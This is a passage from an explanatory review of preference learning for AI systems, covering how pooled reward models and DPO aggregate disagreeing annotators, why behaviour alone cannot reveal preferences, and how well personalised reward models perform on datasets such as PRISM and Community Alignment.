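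Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use ratings against fixed thresholds instead of money. Their reward model gives each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

Φ[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. The paper proves that two extra questions about each answer can, if they ask whether its quality is above a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard normal distribution that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers. Then

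s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For tea, the questions might be whether a cup is drinkable (a threshold of 2) and whether it is good (a threshold of 4). If Ana calls her tea drinkable 84% of the time and good 16% of the time, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so her tea has an average score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If Ben's figures are 98% and 84%, his tea has an average score of about 6 and a standard deviation of about 2. If coffee averages 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, with the same standard deviations as their tea, both would choose tea over coffee 92% of the time, so only their answers to the threshold questions would show that their scores differ.

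This works if "good" means the same thing to Ana and Ben. If Ana is a harsher judge, the method's estimate of her enjoyment of tea will be too low compared with Ben's. Fang and colleagues improved predictions on four datasets, but they derived the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges, so their tests don't show whether people's own answers would determine the scale. They also pooled several people's votes on each comparison, so s combines differences between people with each person's inconsistency.

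### Mistakes that point the same way

Random error can't make someone who prefers tea choose coffee most of the time, but a systematic mistake can. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

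Two sources of systematic mistakes are false beliefs and present bias. Under present bias, the value of an outcome d steps in the future is divided by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. Suppose coffee gives Ana 4 units of utility when she drinks it but takes away 3 the next day, when she is tired, while tea gives her 2 and has no later effect. Tea is better overall, with a total of 2 against coffee's 1. If k is 1 and a step is a day, then when Ana is at the machine, coffee is worth 4 − 3/2, or 2.5, and tea is worth 2, so she prefers coffee. If she ordered five days ahead, coffee would be worth 4/6 − 3/7, or 0.24, and tea 2/6, or 0.33, so she would choose tea.

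At noise level 1, Ana takes coffee on 62% of mornings. A learner that uses the simple logit rule will infer a mild preference for coffee, and each further week of data will increase its certainty. If Ben had the same tastes without Ana's bias, a comparison based on asking each of them twice would count the bias as a difference in what they want.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs, bias and noise level together. They tested it on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one scene, Alice, who doesn't foresee the temptation, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. In another, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as someone who expects to be tempted might.

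The learner was then given three trips by one person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by a longer route that avoided the donut shop. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because someone who simply liked donuts would have no reason to take the detour. A model without present bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes high noise unlikely. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% of the judgements favoured the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so they were about evenly divided.

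False beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose Beth's longer route also leads past the noodle shop, which is closed. If she didn't know it was closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. If she did know, we can't infer from the trip how much she likes noodles.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes their learner would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot discover from behaviour alone how people fail to get what they want.

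They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the way she turns wants into actions. Together these produce her policy, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. The learner sees only the policy. Suppose Ana always takes tea:

| What Ana wants | How she acts | What she drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most | Tea |
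| Coffee | She takes what she wants least | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | She takes tea whatever she wants | Tea |

Any preferences can be matched with any behaviour in this way, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the preferences.

More data don't help because all three explanations give each cup of tea the same probability, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is always 1. If the learner starts with the first explanation 1,000 times as probable as the second, that ratio will be the same after a million cups. With the shared and individual models, in contrast, every morning added a little evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the learner is given the whole policy, including what Ana would do if coffee came with a payment or if she could order five days ahead. The ambiguity remains, so asking her better questions about what she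 would choose can't remove it either.

A preference for simple explanations might seem to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they argue in three steps that this fails:

1. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
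2. "She does this whatever she wants" and "she wants exactly what she does" add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the shortest explanations possible.
3. A realistic explanation also has to specify how far each action falls short of what she wants, and the policy doesn't contain that information. It is therefore probably longer.

The third step is a conjecture, supported by examples of how intricate human biases are. The reversed explanation, in which Ana wants coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants, needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the ordinary one.

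"Similar" leaves some room for disagreement. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the ordinary explanation is about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one, which may be enough to dismiss the reversed one. But the prior does not help reject the explanation that Ana wants exactly what she does, because that is probably shorter than any realistic account. This explanation treats all of her mistakes as things she wanted.

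The choice between these explanations doesn't matter if a machine only has to pour what Ana would have chosen, because they all predict the same cup. It matters if the machine is supposed to do better than she does, for example by steering her away from coffee she will regret. Without assumptions about her planner, whatever the machine does, her behaviour is consistent with some wants that would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

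### Assumptions about people and evidence beyond choices

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving a learner as few as it needs.

The logit rule assumes that people are more likely to choose what they want more, which rules out the possibility that Ana always chooses the opposite of what she wants. The model of present bias adds the assumption that what Ana really wants is her total utility before any discounting for delay. Someone could object that Ana knows best when she is standing at the machine and can smell the coffee. Even when her choices show that she plans one thing and does another, they can't show which of the two deserves more weight.

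Evans and colleagues compared their learner's inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in familiar situations. This comparison can show that a learner draws the same conclusions as people, but not that those conclusions are right. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner that commits to one wrong assumption can become very confident in a wrong answer, so it is safer to keep several models of how people err and weight them by how well they fit the observed choices. Where two models predict the same behaviour, their relative weights will still depend on the prior.

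Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit her choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. They would have to be sure that the number labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

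With people, it is more practical to ask. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner needs people's reasons as well as their choices to tell a considered change of mind from fatigue. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, however, what a person says is also behaviour, so it is evidence of what she wants only if the learner assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is mild, but it has exceptions, since even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. If Cleo drinks coffee every morning and says every afternoon that she wishes she had taken tea, the learner needs an assumption about whether to believe her words or her choices.

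## What happens when an AI system is trained as if everyone shared one preference?

Chatbot developers may have comparisons from thousands of people but only one model to train. Standard methods fit a single set of scores to all the comparisons, just as the shared model fits a single utility gap to everybody's cups. When people's preferences differ, those scores may not describe what anyone wants, or even what people want on average.

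### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu and colleagues describe the usual training process in three steps.

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it on good answers written by people.
2. People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the logit rule turns the gap between two scores, r₁ − r₂, into the chance that people choose answer 1.
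3. Developers adjust the language model to maximise its average score minus τ times its distance from the model in step 1. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved.)

The best solution to the third step multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. If τ is 1, scoring 0.7 higher than a rival doubles an answer's odds against it. If τ is 0.1, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 1,100, so a small error in the scores can greatly change what the chatbot writes.

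Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Because the best solution ties every score to a probability, the gap r₁ − r₂ can be written as

τ × [log(π₁/π₁⁰) − log(π₂/π₂⁰)]

where π⁰ is an answer's starting probability and π its new one. DPO puts this expression into the logit rule and adjusts the language model until it fits people's choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both routes give the same result.

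The model is shared because r depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who is choosing. If 70% of people choose answer 1, training makes its r 0.85 higher than the other answer's. Everyone in the wavering office has that gap, but the same choices could equally have come from the divided office. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats annotators (the people who compare answers) as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

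### What pooled training learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the answers in the data.

If the reward model's predicted win rate for an answer, averaged over its opponents, is below the actual rate, raising the answer's score improves the fit. The two rates are therefore equal for every answer at the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rank players in tournaments.

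In the proof, each answer can be scored independently. A real reward model can't do this because it has to calculate scores from features of the text. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model restricted in this way can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority of choices, however much the minority cares. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example that fits the office. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea by a utility gap of 1 and 30% prefer coffee by a gap of 3. The average gap favours coffee by 0.2, but 53% of choices go to tea. If the coffee lovers' gap grows to 10, the average gap in favour of coffee rises to 2.3, and tea still gets 51% of choices. The coffee lovers already chose coffee 95% of the time, so a stronger preference could barely change their choices.

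Aouad and colleagues also show how much weight pooling gives each person when there are many options. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward points in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's tastes. Each person's weight is the average of P × (1 − P) over the pairs of answers, where P is that person's chance of choosing the first answer. People who are about equally likely to choose either answer in every pair therefore get the most weight, while people whose choices are nearly certain get almost none.

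Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but some poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

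### How a compromise wins

With three options, pooled training can favour one that is worse on average than either of the others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of people.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| People who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| People who mildly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
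| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

When the choice is between medium and long summaries, the first type chooses medium 5% of the time, and the other two types each choose it 73% of the time. The average is 50.3%, and it is the same when the choice is between medium and short. Medium beats long because two types like it slightly more, and although the first type likes it much less, an even stronger dislike could lower that type's 5% by at most 5 points.

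Pooled training gives medium summaries a lead of only 0.013. If the three lengths start out equally likely and τ is 1, the trained model writes medium summaries 33.6% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward would write them 26% of the time. If τ is 0.01, the trained model writes them 64% of the time, while the best policy would almost never write one.

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. With enough voters, medium would win both of its contests, and the training data would record a 50.3% preference as if it were unanimous.

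The result also depends on how consistently people choose. With the same rewards, medium wins 59% of its comparisons if the noise level falls from 1 to 0.5. If it rises to 2, medium wins only 48% and comes last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. In the summary example, people who want long summaries choose them over the other lengths 95 to 98% of the time. If they chose them every time, while everyone else answered as before, long summaries would win.

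### How a third answer changes the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which answers it is compared with, so the winner can change with the mix of answers in the data. Shirali and colleagues show this with an example that has three answers and two equally common types of people. Here, the people are choosing drinks.

| Reward | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
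| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Coffee has the highest average reward and narrowly beats tea, with 50.2% of choices. But tea beats water 57% of the time, compared with 52% for coffee, so tea gains more from each comparison with water. If tea and coffee appear equally often in the data, pooled training ranks coffee first when water makes up less than about 3.7% of the drinks, and tea first when it makes up more. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this threshold.

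In a real dataset, the share of each answer depends partly on how the developers generated the answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, such as paraphrases, and that adding near-copies can change the learned rewards even when nobody's preferences have changed. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

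Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated political groups as the types and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top option. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons' sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

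For one of these questions, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With all four options equally common in the data, the Borda count ranked the third-strongest level of interest first, although it was every group's second or third choice. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Respondents were describing themselves rather than choosing an answer for everyone, so the surveys show how easily such rankings change but not how much harm the changes would do.

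### What the developers would need to know

No method can reliably find the answer that is best on average from anonymous comparisons. In the summary example, the percentages would be the same if everybody preferred medium by a gap of 0.013, and medium would then really be best. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any continuous model of choice, even with only two answers and two types.

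Two comparisons by the same person make a partial correction possible, because they reveal how much utility gaps vary across people. Write g for the average gap between two answers, V for its variance across people, and σ for the logit curve. Standard training assumes that the share of people who choose the first answer is σ(g). Shirali and colleagues add a term:

share ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V

Here σ″ is the curvature of the logit curve. The average gap between medium and long summaries is −0.33, so standard training predicts that 42% of people would choose medium. The correction raises this to 49%, close to the actual 50.3% but still below one half, so a learner can't rely on it to identify the majority's choice when the contest is this close. In a simulation with three types and 40 possible answers, the correction moved DPO's choices towards the best ones, and a stronger correction than the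 theory suggests helped further.

If a representative of every type labels every pair, the learner can find the average reward exactly, by keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the logit rule, the odds that one person prefers medium are exp(her gap). The odds that all three prefer medium, rather than all three preferring long, are the product of their odds:

exp(−3) × exp(1) × exp(1) = exp(−1)

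The logarithm divided by the number of types is −1/3, which is the average gap. However, all three types agree on only 9% of these comparisons, so the learner discards the other 91%. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types, any such loss function that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the average to relabel the data.

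### How much does pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility people get, which they call the distortion. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when there are many possible answers. This means that for any method, some population would get only about 40% of the utility it could have had.

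Their guarantee for pooled training without the penalty in step 3 was 6.4 at this level of consistency. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since improved it to 5.1. The worst case can be far higher with the penalty, because the starting model may rarely give the answers that appear most often in the comparisons. The scores then fit those common answers well but can badly misjudge the answers the model can still choose between.

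Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.5, even with the penalty. It drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. But a better guarantee doesn't always mean a better result. Medium summaries beat both other lengths, so Nash learning would choose medium too.

Tests on more realistic data suggest smaller losses. Shirali and colleagues took a public dataset of chatbot comparisons and simulated three types of annotators, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on the anonymous choices agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on choices that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. In theory, DPO and the reward model should produce the same ranking, so the 22-point gap between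 them presumably comes from difficulties in training. That gap is much larger than the 4.3 points each method lost when the three types' choices were pooled.

Aouad and colleagues had a language model use long interviews with real Americans to play 200 people and compare pairs of chatbot answers. The pooled reward disagreed with the average utility on about 13% of 43,834 pairs. They reduced this to under 8%, without recording who made each choice, by ignoring the size of each majority and looking for scores that ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one as often as possible.

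This works if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a normal distribution, because most choices in every pair then favour the answer with the higher average utility. The improvement is encouraging because the 200 simulated people did not meet this condition exactly. The summary example is much further from meeting it. In each comparison with medium, two types mildly prefer medium and one strongly prefers the other length, so the method would still choose medium.

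Data from real people are harder to interpret. Raj's pooled reward model for PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, correctly predicted 64% of comparisons made by people who were not in its training data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models predict individual preferences, the best model scored below 76% in every subject area. The paper suggests that models with no information about the user still beat chance because personal preferences partly overlap with general ones. Neither figure measures how much accuracy is lost by pooling, because some of the errors are on comparisons that people would answer differently if asked again.

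The most direct evidence from human ratings comes from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and found low distortion when everyone always chose the coffee they rated higher. This shows that pooling preferences can do little harm even when tastes differ. But the calculation assumes that one point on the rating scale is worth the same to everyone, and four coffees are much simpler than the answers a chatbot can give.

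### What developers record about annotators

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about their annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset and compares it with PRISM and with HH, which Anthropic released in 2022.

| Dataset | Annotators | Annotators per prompt | What they record |
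|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 1 | Which of two answers is better |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1 | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | The best of four answers |

According to *MixDPO* (2026), HH has no information about the annotator behind each comparison, so researchers cannot use it to study how groups differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both describe their annotators and link each one to several conversations. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes explain their choices, for a whole conversation in PRISM and for a particular pair of answers in Community Alignment.

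Researchers can use these records to fit individual or hierarchical models. Ten people's answers to the same prompt also show how much people disagree, but not how much of that disagreement persists.

Even a varied group of annotators can't reveal their different preferences if the answers they compare are all alike. If every summary is of medium length, for example, an annotator who wants a short one has no way to show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that standard methods struggled to learn differences in cultural values even from the PRISM dataset, because the candidate answers were too similar.

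### The case for one shared reward

Treating disagreement as noise is right for some questions. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM in which someone asks a chatbot who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018, and the other names his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa. An annotator who chose Zuma would probably be mistaken, and a chatbot that learned her apparent preference would serve her badly. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

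Even then, developers should record which standard the annotators applied. Annotators chose the more helpful answer for one part of HH and the less harmful answer for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher than the safe one | Correct on which answer is more helpful |
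|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 13% | 66% |

In the last row, the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and the range is wide where the two standards conflict. The researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. When they used the average score instead, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range. A shared reward model can therefore work better when it represents disagreement, even if it doesn't identify the source.

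Pooling also gives the right order if differences between people affect every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when each person's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Many everyday differences in taste may come close to this. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because one small group cares far more about that answer than about the others.

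The average reward is also a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and pooling gives those people less influence. In the summary example, a medium summary gives every type a reward of 1, while a short or long one gives two of the three types nothing. Someone who cares most about the worst-off could reasonably prefer the medium summary.

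But pooled training doesn't rank options by how the worst-off fare, and it would rank medium last if people's choices were noisier. Comparisons can't identify the worst-off either, because adding 10 to all of one type's rewards wouldn't change any choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary shifts. They weight everyone equally, but add that policymakers might sometimes want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

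The alternatives to a shared reward also have drawbacks. A separate reward model for each type takes more training and storage, and most people make too few comparisons to train a model of their own. Halpern and colleagues add that a chatbot tailored to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A developer who accepts these drawbacks still needs a shared model for new users, whose preferences are unknown.

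## How well do personal reward models work with few choices per person?

Most people compare too few chatbot answers to train a reward model of their own. The usual remedy is to learn a few scoring functions from everybody's choices and then learn from each person only how much she cares about each function:

her reward for an answer = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + w_K × φ_K

Each φ is a score for the answer from a function shared by everyone. Each person has her own K weights. The logit rule converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that she prefers one answer to the other.

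Suppose the learner has found two functions that score drinks, one for caffeine and one for sweetness. Coffee scores 2 and 0, tea 1 and 0, and hot chocolate 0 and 2. If Ana's weights are −1 and 0.5, coffee is worth −2 to her, tea −1 and hot chocolate 1. She chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.73 and hot chocolate over tea with probability 0.88. Ben's weights are 1 and 0, so he chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.27.

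LoRe (low-rank reward modelling; Bose and colleagues, 2025) is one version of this design. It uses an existing reward model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and each φ is a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used embeddings of 4,096 numbers and usually eight φ functions, so a new person adds eight unknowns instead of 4,096.

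The functions have no fixed meaning. The learner could replace caffeine and sweetness with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and make the same forecasts. LoRe requires each person's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to one. With a single function, it must therefore rank all drinks the same way for everybody, so it needs a second function to represent both Ana and Ben.

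In simulations, a few comparisons per person are enough to fit a personal reward model when the relevant features are already known. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using personal reward models as a jury that votes on a chatbot's answers. Freedman simulated people whose rewards were weighted sums of six moral features, such as care and loyalty. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated rewards ranked 86 to 91% of pairs of answers correctly. The paper also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to infer a person's weights. However, Freedman's learner was given the six correct features, which a learner with real data would have to discover.

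### Why the number of raters matters

Barreto and colleagues proved a guarantee for models of this kind. According to Freedman, it shows how the error depends on both the number of raters and the number of training examples.

In the mixed office, the number of people and the number of choices per person affect the error differently. If m people make n choices each, the average squared error in the estimated tea rate of the whole office is (0.04 + 0.17/n)/m. More choices per person shrink only the second term, so with 100 people the typical error never falls below two percentage points, however many choices each person makes. Scoring functions have the same problem, because a million comparisons from two people can't reveal a taste that neither of them has.

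In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how varied the users must be. In his model, the learner serves a fixed group of users repeatedly and refits the functions and weights after every choice. Regret is the total reward users lose when the answer the learner ranks first is not their best one. Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the functions could change some user's best answer. If the condition holds, regret stays below a fixed limit forever. If it fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

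Suppose nobody in the office cares about sweetness. The learner then can't infer from their choices which drinks are sweet. When a new colleague with a sweet tooth arrives, the learner can't predict which drinks she'll like, because it has no function for sweetness. It would have learned one if some of the others had cared about sweetness, independently of how they felt about caffeine.

The theorem doesn't cover that new colleague because it counts regret only for existing users, for whom the mistake about sweetness is harmless. Kang also assumes that everyone's best answer beats the runner-up by a fixed margin and that rewards change smoothly with the model's parameters. Under these assumptions, an error that no existing user's choices could reveal should not change any of their best answers. The diversity condition then appears to hold automatically, so the logarithmic case would never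 apply. Kang's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't mention diversity. The argument for varied raters is better suited to new users, and Kang notes that research on transfer learning uses similar conditions for new tasks.

His experiments are simulations too. With ten users and ten hidden features, nearly all the regret came early in a run of 400,000 rounds.

### How many comparisons real people provide

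The two main datasets of real people are PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM's 1,500 participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to several language models, often about values and controversial topics. Few of them talked for long. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations, who averaged about six each. In Eldagla and colleagues' version of the data, the typical person had 15 comparisons in the test set.

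Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 people in five countries, and many of its annotators each gave far more data. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 English-speaking annotators who had each made at least 50 comparisons, with a median of 225.

### Does the personal part improve predictions?

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into an average for the population and a personal departure from it:

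her weights = population weights + personal departure

They let weights be negative and penalised large values of both parts, which pulls each person's weights towards the population's. After fitting the model, they set every personal departure to zero and measured how much accuracy changed.

Adding a personal part to the reward model hardly improved its predictions. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted 67% of held-back choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from learning what the population likes. The result was the same without the penalty on personal departures, and for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted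 to somebody else.

They also tried adding new people by learning the functions and population weights from 140 annotators, then fitting only the personal part for 60 others.

| Comparisons from each new person | Population weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are small and mostly within the noise, but none of them favours personal weights.

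LoRe did worse than the original reward model, at 61%, although it fitted 99.5% of its training choices. Bose and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy, which Eldagla and colleagues traced to a formatting bug in the released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could distinguish them by the brackets. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, and LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that it had affected the published figures.

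To check whether the method could find personal preferences, the researchers tested it on preferences they had created themselves. They built 60 artificial users who often disagreed about the same answers. Each user's own reward predicted about 91% of that user's choices, compared with 52% for one shared reward. They also planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's embeddings. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

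These checks are easier to pass than they look. On the artificial users, a model with only one function reached 89%, so most of the planted disagreement was between users on opposite sides of a single question. The planted groups in PRISM were opposites by design. So the method can find two opposing camps, but it might miss many small differences in taste. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker preferences, or preferences the embeddings represent differently, could still exist. The answers people compared may also have been too similar to reveal differences in their preferences, as other researchers found for PRISM.

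### Learning a better starting point

Cai and colleagues suspected that fitting every person's weights from scratch was the problem. Their method, meta reward modelling, trains on people whose choices are already available. For each person, it starts from the same shared weights, adjusts them in one small step using a tenth of that person's training comparisons, and tests the result on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the scoring functions so that the next small step works better. People whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this update.

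The researchers tested the method on PRISM and on a set of Reddit summaries that 40 people had compared. Each of these people had made thousands of comparisons, but the researchers trained on only 100 or 150 from each, and gave the model 50 from each new person.

| | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons each | Reddit, 150 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
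| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta-learning, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta-learning, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The third row is the fairer comparison, because most of the other methods used the older embeddings. In that row, the gain over one shared reward is half a point on PRISM and about one point on Reddit. Four other personal methods did no better than the shared reward on PRISM.

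Accuracy for new people rose as they supplied more comparisons. For a method like LoRe, this is compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' result, despite the apparent conflict. LoRe has no population weights to start from, so a new person's first comparisons may mainly help it learn what everybody likes. Meta-learning starts from shared weights, so its improvement, though small, is better evidence of real personal differences.

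Some people's results are much worse than the averages. For the worst-served tenth of people in PRISM, meta-learning was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Part of this is bad luck, because the lowest-scoring group includes people whose scores were low by chance. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%.

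### Describing a person in words

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of weights with a written description. A language model reads a few of the user's earlier comparisons and describes what she seems to want from the current conversation. It then writes a scoring scheme, such as 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy, and applies it to each answer. The researchers first trained the model on examples written by a stronger model, then rewarded it for predicting users' choices correctly.

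P-GenRM was tested on two datasets that earlier researchers had filtered to make personal differences matter more. One contains 720 people from PRISM, and the other contains 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. With three earlier comparisons from each user, P-GenRM correctly predicted 65.3% of choices on PRISM and 72.7% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 63.3% and 67.2% for a conventional shared reward model.

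On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two comparisons, the office would therefore do better to use the shared model. The researchers suggest that three is the smallest number that lets the model check whether a user is consistent. The earlier rule that two types require three choices each is a separate point about populations. Chance may have exaggerated the eight-point gain from the third comparison, since a fourth added nothing and there were only 131 users, with standard errors of around two points.

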